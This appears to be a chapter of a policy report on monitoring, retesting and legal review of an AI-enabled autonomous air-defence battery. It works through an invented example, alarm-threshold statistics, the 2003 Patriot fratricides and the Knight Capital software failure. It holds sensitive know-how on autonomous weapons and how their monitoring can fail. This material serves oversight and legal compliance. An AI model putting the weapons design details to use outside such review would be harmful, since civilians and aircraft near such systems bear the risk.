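According to the Department of Defense guidebook, run-time assurance makes software more complex, adds to the computing load and requires a boundary of safe behaviour that is difficult to define. Hobbs and colleagues add that using a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Even so, a safeguard that blocks known dangerous combinations is worth having on a battery beside a town.

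### What to record

A monitor reacts within seconds but will not detect a slow change over several months. Detecting slow changes requires records of the connections between components as well as the components.

| Record | Example from the battery | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs at each connection | The track the radar sent and the track the classifier received | Late, missing or altered data |
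| Software versions and settings | The version of every component at each launch | A problem that began with an update |
| Disagreements | The classifier reports a drone, but the interrogator has a friendly reply | A possible failure before it does harm |
| Supervisor's actions | Each approval or halt, and how long it took | A crew that approves everything |
| Near misses | The supervisor halts a launch at a light aircraft | How often one person prevented a disaster |
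| Outcomes | What the interceptor hit and where debris fell | Harm that the battery's own data do not show |

Outcomes are the easiest thing to leave out of monitoring, because someone has to check them on site. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) notes that technical measures of a module or system may not match its performance in operations. For example, the classifier might meet its accuracy target every month while debris keeps falling on the same street.

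The records should also help engineers find the causes of problems. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends building tools into an autonomous system that record its internal picture of the world and the steps behind its decisions. These tools can help engineers tell a coding error from a faulty sensor or poor training data, but they may produce more data than anyone can use. The battery could keep all data from the minute before to the minute after each launch, halt or disagreement, and only a summary of the rest. All its components must use the same clock so that engineers can reconstruct the order of events.

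Detailed logs would also help an enemy. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that an adversary could use audit tools to learn how an algorithm works and then attack it. The logs therefore need as much protection as the battery's software.

### Who holds the data and who may act

The unit needs its own records immediately, because it may face the same problem that night. The ministry needs copies from every unit, and the contractor needs enough detail to find and fix faults. The ministry should own the data, since a unit may lose them and a contractor may have reasons to withhold them. Sari and Evans point out that industry has no obligation to ensure that its products comply with the law of armed conflict, while the state may deploy only systems that comply.

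American test rules partly provide for monitoring in service. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test strategies for AI-enabled and autonomous systems to include a monitoring plan, which must identify changes in design or environment that may require further tests. Programme managers must decide in advance which criteria will trigger those tests. Test organisations must support automatic alerts, the ability to return to earlier software or safer modes, and timely detection of changes in the data a system receives. They must also help shape contracts so that the government can examine the developer's models and training data.

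These rules apply to an AI-enabled battery even if it is exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09. But they do not cover systems that use reinforcement learning or generative AI, and the test office that issued them has since lost much of its staff.

Monitoring must lead to action, because data alone will not stop a dangerous weapon. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes monitoring as a loop in which a signal crosses a threshold and triggers an action that someone has authority to take. It recommends recording the system's state, the trigger, the action and the reason each time this happens.

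The battery's supervisor could switch off automatic fire immediately, and the commander could tighten any limit. Only the ministry office that approved the limits could relax them or allow new software. Tighter limits may let more drones through, so the office should have to confirm or reverse the commander's decision within a day or two. The contractor could propose a repair but not install it on its own authority.

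### How many errors should set off an alarm

Suppose the ministry retests the classifier on the traffic near the flying club, measures an error rate of 0.5%, and accepts that rate under the new limits. The battery makes 2,000 classifications a month, so it should average ten errors, but chance alone will produce seven in some months and 14 in others. An alarm set at 11 errors would often go off even though the error rate had not changed.

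If errors are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of each monthly total. The table compares three possible alarms.

| Alarm at | False alarms at the tested rate | Chance of catching a doubled rate in one month |
|---|---|---|
| 16 errors or more | 5% of months | 84% |
| 19 or more | 0.7% of months | 62% |
| 22 or more | 0.07% of months | 36% |

Setting the alarm at 19 is a reasonable compromise. One battery would have a false alarm about every 12 years, and a force of twelve batteries would have about one a year. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would miss it in 38% of months but would have about an 85% chance of catching it within two months. A ministry that could check alarms quickly might prefer 16.

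The total number of errors can stay the same while the errors become more dangerous. Ten errors might be nine birds and one light aircraft marked as drones, or one bird and nine light aircraft. Analysts should therefore count mistakes about crewed aircraft separately and set a much lower threshold for them. They should also count an aircraft that circles all afternoon as one case, since it could otherwise set off the alarm by itself.

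All these figures assume that people find and count every error. If crews find only half, they will count about five in a normal month and about ten after the rate doubles. The ministry expects ten in a normal month, so the alarm would fail to sound in more than 99% of months with a doubled rate. If the alarm were set at 12 to suit the lower count, it would sound falsely in about 0.5% of normal months, but it would catch a doubled rate in only about 30% of the months when one occurred.

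Two reviewers can estimate how many errors they are missing by checking the same recordings separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one finds eight errors in a month's recordings, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so those six are probably about half of the total, which would be 12. Together they found ten different errors and probably missed two. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases.

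### Failures too rare to count

The ministry cannot detect the rarest failures from monthly counts, and these may be the worst. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the rarity of many grave failures as a reason to continue testing after fielding. A battery that fires at a crewed aircraft once in 10,000 engagements would do so on average once in 50 years, and the ministry would probably retire it before then. A force of twelve would take about four years to produce one case, and the ministry would learn of the fault only after a battery had destroyed an aircraft.

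Warning signs are far more common than the failure itself. Suppose this failure happens in two steps. The controller proposes a launch despite a garbled friendly reply in one engagement in 100, and the supervisor then misses the problem one time in 100. The first step will occur about twice a year at one battery and 24 times a year across twelve. If the total across all twelve rises to 48 a year, analysts can investigate before anyone dies.

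Pooling also helps detect a rise in ordinary errors. If the classifier's error rate rises by half at every battery, an alarm set at 19 errors a month detects the change at any one battery in only about 18% of months. The expected total for twelve batteries is 120 errors a month, and a pooled alarm set at 148 has about the same rate of false alarms but would detect the same rise in about 99% of months. But if the rate doubled at only one battery, the pooled alarm would go off in about 6% of months, so each battery still needs its own alarm.

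Checking for disagreements between components will not reveal a mistake that they all make. In 2003, several Patriot sites misidentified the F/A-18 as a missile. The ministry should therefore also compare the battery's tracks with information from outside the network, such as flight plans, civilian radar and recovered debris.

### What defeats monitoring

Jamming can cut the link that carries the records, often when the battery is most likely to fail. The controller should store the records to send later and give each a serial number so that analysts can see gaps. Otherwise, analysts may mistake a month with half its records missing for an unusually good one.

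An interceptor sends data only until it explodes or loses contact, and the explosion can destroy any remaining evidence, so nobody may know what happened in its last second. Suppose that in 200 engagements analysts find two wrongful hits and cannot determine the outcome of another 20. The rate of wrongful hits could be anywhere from 1%, if none of those 20 was a wrongful hit, to 11%, if all were. Analysts who report only the 1% figure are assuming the best about engagements that may have gone wrong.

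Even with complete records, analysts may not be able to determine what a target was. Debris may fall in a river or behind enemy lines. A drone that the classifier marks as a bird may crash in a field without anyone noticing. Analysts should keep a separate category for unidentified objects, because counting them as correct classifications would make the error rate look too low.

Secrecy is a harder problem. If an ally owns the neighbouring battery, its logs would show how far its radar can detect a drone and when that radar fails. Conn and colleagues expect even a developer's record of a weapon's autonomous capabilities to stay fairly confidential or secret. The allies could exchange less, perhaps only the time and number of each disputed track and what the object turned out to be. These details would be enough to find a loop of false confirmation without revealing how either radar works.

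Finally, an alarm may reach people who cannot or will not act. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to military AI, says monitoring includes both reporting incidents and acting on the reports. The US military did not do the second before the 2003 war. The Patriot's friend-or-foe check had performed poorly in exercises, but nobody secured a robust repair. A named person also needs to decide, by a set deadline, whether an alarm requires new tests or a new legal review.

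### Monitoring in wartime

A commander may object that these measures are impractical in war because crews are tired, communication links fail, and sending a lot of data by radio can reveal a unit's position. Assaad and Dorsey note that companies often correct errors with software updates after release, which may be difficult in military settings.

Ukraine's experience suggests that collecting the data, at least, is possible. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, had gathered about two million hours of battlefield video since 2022 from more than 15,000 drone crews. Under a government scheme, drone units also earn points for strikes they document on video and can exchange the points for equipment. Crews under fire will evidently supply records if the process is simple and they benefit from it.

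The comparison is limited, partly because people piloted most of those drones. Having a large video archive also doesn't mean that anyone searches it for a weapon's mistakes. Points for successful strikes give crews no reason to report near misses, but a ministry could reward those reports too, for example with priority for repairs.

A fast pace of operations can also make checks more urgent. Assaad and Dorsey cite reports from Gaza about AI systems that helped Israeli forces choose targets. The systems reportedly produced large numbers of targets and contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm, partly because of technical inaccuracy. They advised people and were not autonomous weapons, but a battery that fires without human approval leaves even less time to catch an error.

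The US Navy's experience in the Red Sea suggests that acting on monitoring data is harder than collecting it. Warning signs were available aboard the USS *Gettysburg* during combat operations, but the strike group did little to address the friend-or-foe identification failures.

A wartime monitoring programme can be simple. The controller can keep a log automatically, a crew member can copy it to a drive at each change of shift, and analysts far from the front can count errors and disagreements. If a battery's records stop arriving for more than a few days, the ministry should return the battery to an earlier stage of fielding, with a person approving each launch, until the records resume. In a mass attack the commander may still have to restore automatic fire, but would know that nobody has recently checked how the battery behaves.

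## Deciding when a change or an incident calls for new tests or a new legal review

A ministry that learns of an update, an alarm or an accident has to decide whether to test the weapon again and whether to repeat the legal review. Sometimes only one is necessary. Tests show how the weapon behaves now, while a legal review determines whether the state may use it, where and against what. If mechanics replace the invented battery's cooling fans, engineers should run some tests, but the change doesn't call for a new legal review. Moving the unaltered battery to a port beside a busy civilian airfield may raise substantial legal questions.

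### When a modified weapon counts as new

Article 36 requires a review of "new" weapons without defining the word. The ICRC's 2006 guide includes weapons that are new only to the state acquiring them, and any existing weapon "modified in a way that alters its function". The same entry also includes weapons modified after passing a review. It sets no minimum size for the modification, so taken literally it would require a legal review of every software patch.

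Governments and scholars have mostly set a higher threshold. A Belgian officer quoted on the ICRC's blog said that Belgium reviews weapons already in its arsenal when a modification, such as an added accessory, alters their function. The Australian Department of Defence requires a legal review of any "materially modified" weapon before it enters service. Buchan would also decide case by case whether a change is material, and would count altering defensive software so that it pursues attackers into their own computer networks, but not making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel.

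The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) applies a similar test to weapons that soldiers alter at the front, such as the commercial drones that Ukrainians rigged to drop grenades. A modified weapon needs a new national review if the change alters its mission or purpose, or significantly alters its performance. For example, modifying a howitzer round to scatter smaller munitions requires a new review, while modestly extending its range does not.

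The post also quotes a US Army regulation under which a review lapses once the weapon is "no longer the same system or capability described in the legal review request", so the wording of the request matters. A request that described the battery only as "an air-defence system for use against drones" would still fit almost any later version. Engineers could tell when a change called for a new review if the request stated that the classifier gets no more than one track in 1,000 wrong and that the radar updates each track twice a second.

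With any threshold, someone may have to study a change to learn whether it is material, as New Zealand pointed out in Geneva. The Lieber Institute post offers a practical solution. A qualified legal adviser first carries out a preliminary review to decide only whether the weapon needs a full one. This would also work for software, provided the adviser sees test results as well as the maker's description.

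### Five changes to one battery

The last column of the table applies Buchan's test of material change and the ICRC's principle that reviewers must consider how forces expect to use a weapon.

| Change | Example | What to test again | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | The radar's maker smooths its tracks | Everything that uses the tracks | Only if the battery's behaviour changes materially |
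| Retrained classifier | The maker adds slow drones to the training data | Error rates for each kind of track, then the whole battery | Yes, if the risk to crewed aircraft rises |
| New partner on the data link | An ally's radar joins the network | The partner with each component | Yes, if the battery may fire on the partner's tracks alone |
| New theatre | The battery moves to the port | Performance with local traffic and weather | Yes, if reviewers did not expect such use |
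| New enemy tactic | Drones fly like light aircraft | Performance against the tactic | Disputed, but the old factual findings no longer hold |

Retraining can change a classifier's numerical settings without changing its code, so a log of code changes might not record it. Suppose retraining cuts the classifier's total errors from ten a month to six but raises its errors about light aircraft from one to four. The battery is now more dangerous to the flying club, even though the maker can truthfully report 40% fewer errors.

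A new partner system with four operating states adds 6 × 16, or 96, pairs of states to the battery's 240, and nobody has tested any of the new pairs. Whether the addition also requires a new legal review depends on what the controller may do with the partner's tracks. The battery's function hardly changes if the tracks only appear on the supervisor's display, but it changes a great deal if the controller may launch at an object that its own radar has never detected. The Lieber Institute's *Same but Different* warns that it may be "cavalier" to leave targeting software unreviewed in a system of many interconnected components, even when an operator makes the final decision to fire.

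Moving a weapon to a new theatre can make its test results useless, even if the weapon itself hasn't changed. A classifier that mistakes one light aircraft in ten for a drone makes ten such errors a month near the flying club, where light aircraft are 5% of its tracks. It would make 40 at the port, where they are 20% of the same number of tracks. The ICRC notes in its guide that a weapon may pass a review when used in one manner and fail when used in another. Reviewers who expected the battery to guard one base have not assessed its use at the port. Britain's stated policy, which Buchan quotes, is to review a system again after any change in its "use or capability", so the move would probably require a new review under that policy.

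A second review can also end in a new restriction. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) describes reviews as a way to keep out inherently unlawful weapons and to restrict a weapon's use where the weapon cannot predictably and reliably comply with the law. Copeland's proposed functional review, described in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), would make such restrictions easier to write. Reviewers would test each targeting function in scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations, and might find that the weapon can perform a function lawfully in some scenarios but not others. If the original reviewers had included a busy airfield among their scenarios, the ministry would already know whether it could move the battery to the port.

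The enemy's new tactic is the hardest of the five to fit into Article 36, because the state has changed nothing. Buchan's test covers changes to the weapon or to the state's method of using it, and an opponent's behaviour is neither. Yet if drones begin to fly like light aircraft, the reviewers' figures no longer describe the battery's expected performance, and the good-faith argument for reopening the review is strongest. The commander cannot wait for that argument to be resolved, because the duty to take precautions applies to the next launch. Some tactics could even turn the weapon against civilians. Buchan gives the example of altering a school bus so that an AI system classifies it as a military transport vehicle.

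The state's response to a tactic is often itself a modification. If the ministry sets the controller to fire at slow tracks that it used to leave alone, the ministry has relaxed a rule that protected civilian aircraft. That is a material change, even if it takes only a few lines of code.

### What one update reopens

The radar belongs to five of the battery's 15 pairs of components, and each pair has 16 combinations of states. When the radar gets new software, 80 of the 240 combinations therefore have to be tested again. The share is larger when testers cover combinations of three or more components.

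| Combinations covered | Number in all | Reopened by one update | Share reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two components | 240 | 80 | One third |
| Every three | 1,280 | 640 | Half |
| Every four | 3,840 | 2,560 | Two thirds |
| Every five | 6,144 | 5,120 | Five sixths |
| All six | 4,096 | 4,096 | All |

Retesting the 80 pairs that involve the radar, a third of the 240 total, takes at least 16 tests. Each test puts the radar in one state alongside five other components, so it covers only five of those pairs. Covering all 240 pairs takes about 20 tests, which take two days, so testers may as well repeat the whole set.

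When the testers combined a degraded classifier with a slow data link, they used tracks from the old radar software. The 160 pairs that do not include the radar can therefore safely go without retesting only if the new software sends the other components much the same data as before.

If all six makers release software twice a year, the battery receives 12 updates a year. Covering every combination of four components takes at least 256 tests. At ten tests a day, repeating them after every update would take at least 307 days a year. Bundling the updates into two releases a year would reduce the minimum to about 51 days. The ministry would still need a separate process for urgent repairs, perhaps with a person approving every launch until the full tests are complete.

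Statistical claims also apply only to the version tested. The 300 clean trials that put the rate of wrongful launches below 1% were run on the old version. After an update that can affect launch decisions, testers must either run new trials or explain why the old ones still count. For a retrained classifier, they can replay recorded tracks through both versions overnight and examine every track that the two classify differently. This doesn't work for new radar software, because the old software produced the recorded tracks.

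A change may need new tests or a new legal review even if the maker labels it "minor". The label usually describes how much of a component the maker has altered, which is a poor guide to the effect on the components that depend on it. Suppose the radar's maker smooths its tracks to give crews a steadier picture. The change affects a few lines of code, and the radar still meets its specification. But the classifier had learned to recognise birds partly by their jittery tracks, so it now marks many birds as drones. The radar's maker could not have known this without access to the classifier.

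The ministry should therefore require each maker to report any change in what its component sends out, including its timing, format and range of values. Pump Court Chambers, a group of barristers, advises defence companies to keep logs that show what changed between releases and what the change does not affect. This advice is sensible, though it comes from a post promoting legal services. Even a perfect log covers only one maker's part, so someone with access to the whole battery has to work out how the change affects the other components.

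### Seven servers out of eight

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after an incomplete software update. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. The change must have seemed harmless, since nobody was using Power Peg.

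Seven years later, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Engineers meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. From 27 July they installed the update in stages, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed server.

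When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were already filled, but did not pass this information to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

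Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automatic e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading started, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders.

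Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case.

Moving the counter in 2005, reusing the flag and missing the server caused damage only in combination. The SEC thought that a written rule requiring a double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster, and so could a rule requiring a retest when the counter was moved. Both rules would be easy for a ministry to adopt.

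In the invented example, the ministry cannot update all twelve batteries at once. Old and new software versions will exchange tracks for days or weeks, so testers need to try an updated battery linked to one that has not been updated, as well as two updated ones. Each controller should also report the versions it is running, since an installation record may be wrong. Before engineers rely on reverting to earlier software as a safeguard, they should test it with the data that other systems send now.

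### Weapons that learn in service

Knight's staff at least chose when to change their software, whereas a weapon that learns in service changes without anyone making that choice. The battery's classifier does not learn in service, but suppose a later version adjusted itself each day to the tracks it had processed.

McFarland and Assaad argue that it is difficult to review a weapon only before release if it keeps learning afterwards. Reviewers would have to foresee everything the weapon might encounter, how each encounter might alter its behaviour, and whether every result would be lawful. McFarland and Assaad think this may be infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems. Many scholars therefore favour periodic reviews after fielding. But Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, and a review that examines only what the weapon has already learned comes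 too late, because the weapon may have been acting in unreviewed ways for weeks.

They conclude that reviews in the field are lawful only if each one covers both the weapon's present behaviour and whatever the weapon might reasonably learn before the next review. In practice, this means limiting how far the weapon can learn. Within those limits, the weapon may get better at a fixed task without another review, as long as the risk of unlawful behaviour does not rise. For example, it might learn to aim ahead of a moving target. But if it learned to attack closer to civilians than the original reviewers had accepted, people would have to review it again, even if it now hit more targets.

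The limit for the later classifier could be a number of errors. Suppose engineers keep 10,000 recorded tracks of light aircraft. The classifier gets 40 of them wrong today, and reviewers have approved its use with up to 100 errors. Before the classifier adopts anything it has learned, the software tests the change on the recordings and rejects it if it would bring the total errors added that week above ten. The classifier cannot exceed the approved level in less than six weeks, so a review every six weeks would be frequent enough. The guarantee covers only aircraft like those in the recordings, and the classifier could still learn a new kind of mistake about something nobody had recorded.

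Buchan rejects continuous review, but disagrees with McFarland and Assaad less than that suggests. A learned behavior that puts more civilians at risk would probably count as a material change under Buchan's test too, but only McFarland and Assaad would require the state to arrange in advance to detect it.

If a force has twelve batteries and each learns from its own traffic, the ministry soon has twelve different classifiers to review. It can no longer pool their records as evidence about a single design, which makes rare failures much harder to detect. The ministry would do better to collect the data, retrain one classifier centrally, test it and send the same version to every battery, although the force would then respond more slowly to the enemy.

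### Reviews near the front

Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two American military lawyers, are mainly concerned about speed. Writing for the Lieber Institute, they describe a scenario discussed at a symposium in May 2025, in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons stop recognising them as targets. Engineers can update the software, but the enemy will soon change its disguise again, so updates may have to arrive within hours. McKee and Colclough believe the US Army's central review office cannot keep up with changes this fast.

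They propose three remedies. Legal advisers in a unit could do an initial review and send it up the chain for final approval. Headquarters could review a basic system once and let legal staff in the theatre review modifications to it. Or the central office could set up a fast-track board that uses AI to sort urgent cases.

They cite the pace of innovation in Ukraine but do not document any American weapon that legal review delayed too long. W. Hays Parks, the Army's reviewing authority from 1979 to 2003, knew of no backlog caused by legal reviews, according to the Lieber Institute post on field-modified weapons. But his experience dates from before front-line units could retrain a weapon's software, so it is only modest reassurance.

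Lack of expertise is a more serious problem than delay. Buchan accepts that commanders may conduct reviews with their legal advisers, but doubts that they will have the technical knowledge AI requires, or access to people who have it. If an update enables a weapon to recognise tanks covered in tyres, a unit's lawyer can't tell from reading the update whether the weapon will also attack a farm lorry loaded with tyres.

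The proposal to review a basic system once and delegate modifications comes closest to meeting McFarland and Assaad's condition. The central review could define which changes theatre staff may approve and what evidence they need. For the battery, they might approve a retrained classifier if the target types and area stayed the same and it made no more errors about crewed aircraft than the old one on a large set of recorded tracks. The computer could run that test overnight. Any other change would go to the ministry, and a person would approve each launch while the unit waited for a decision.

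An initial review by the unit is riskier if soldiers may use the weapon before final approval, because the change might increase the danger to civilians in the meantime. The fast-track board has the advantage of leaving the decision with specialists. But if its AI sorts cases by the makers' own descriptions, it may put a dangerous update labelled "minor" last.

### After an incident

Suppose the battery fires at a light aircraft from the flying club, and the explosion forces the pilot to make an emergency landing. The crew should save the data, including the software versions, the settings and the messages from the neighbouring battery, before anyone restarts or updates a component, since either could erase evidence. The neighbouring battery's owner must save its own copy. Crew members should write down what they saw before they discuss it with one another.

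Within minutes, the commander should stop automatic fire at slow tracks. The ministry should then extend the restriction to all twelve batteries, because they share the classifier. Shutting the batteries down would leave the bases open to attack, so a narrower limit is usually better if the records show which launches are dangerous. Even a temporary restriction needs a quick check for side effects. After the Tornado was shot down in 2003, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby, and by Hawley's account the order to return them to ready status led to the loss of the F/A-18.

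To find the cause, engineers can replay the recorded data through the same software versions and change one condition at a time. In this case, the radar had been jammed, its track was sparse, and the neighbouring battery had reported the aircraft as hostile.

| Radar track | Neighbour's "hostile" report | Result of the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Present | Launch |
| Full | Present | No launch |
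| Sparse | Absent | No launch |
| Full | Absent | No launch |

The launch required both conditions, so this was an interaction failure, and the engineers would have missed it if they had inspected either battery alone. If replaying the original conditions had not produced a launch, they would have known that their records lacked a relevant detail, such as the exact timing of a message.

Lawyers from outside the unit and the weapons programme should decide whether anyone broke the law. A reasonable mistake about a target is not automatically a violation, so they need to find out what people knew at the time, including whether the supervisor had seen similar errors, and whether the ministry had installed an update without testing it. They should examine the ministry's decisions as closely as the crew's, since the crew may have followed every instruction. The Geneva text on incidents concerns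 possible violations, but the ministry has good reason to investigate a near miss in the same way.

The correction should address more than the exact fault that caused the incident. In October 2011, less than a year before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm fixed that system, but the SEC found that it did not broadly consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems. The ministry could make the same mistake by teaching the classifier to recognise the flying club's model of aircraft. A better correction would stop the controller from treating a neighbour's report as independent confirmation of a sparse track.

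The correction is a modification, so at least 80 pairs of states need testing again. Testers should replay the incident to confirm that the battery now holds fire, but the replay counts as only one trial. They also need to check that the battery still stops real drones when the radar is jammed.

Other users need a warning before the repair is ready, because waiting for a complete explanation could expose another aircraft to the same fault. These users may include allied forces and units that use the same classifier in a different weapon. A useful warning states the affected versions, the conditions that led to the launch and a temporary limit on use. It can leave out secrets such as the radar's range.

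### When every supplier delivered a working part

After such an incident, the makers of the radar and the classifier can each show that their product met its specification, and the ally who owns the neighbouring battery may say the same about the battery. All three may be right, but someone must still be held accountable for the launch.

The state whose forces fired is primarily responsible to other countries and the people harmed. Goussac and Liivoja wrote for the Lieber Institute that the duty to review the weapon also stays with the state. Buchan adds that a state buying a weapon cannot rely on the seller's view of its legality or on another state's review. One reason is that the buyer may combine the weapon with equipment the seller never considered. The ministry chose to join these components and connect them to the neighbour, so it must be able to show that somebody assessed the combination.

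One named official within the state should approve each combination of component versions and have the power to refuse an update. Otherwise the radar office and the classifier office can each approve its own part without anyone deciding on the battery as a whole.

Contracts can then divide the costs and the work. The ministry could pay a lead contractor to take responsibility for how the whole battery performs, or keep that responsibility itself. Every supplier should have to announce all changes, hand over its data after an incident and help with the replay. If no contract covers how the parts work together, the ministry may find it hard to recover money from a company whose part met its specification. A supplier that concealed a known fault has a weaker defence. Pump Court Chambers warns that courts in several jurisdictions have been willing to question companies and their managers about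 what they supplied and what they knew, though it names no cases.

It is harder to impose obligations on an ally than on a contractor. The ally may have had its own duties when it reported the aircraft as hostile, but its error does not excuse a ministry that let the report trigger a launch without checking how reliable such reports were. The two governments should agree beforehand to save their logs after an incident, tell each other about updates, and let either side cut the link. Each battery could also send its software version with its tracks, so that the controller could block automatic firing on a report from any version that nobody had tested with its own.
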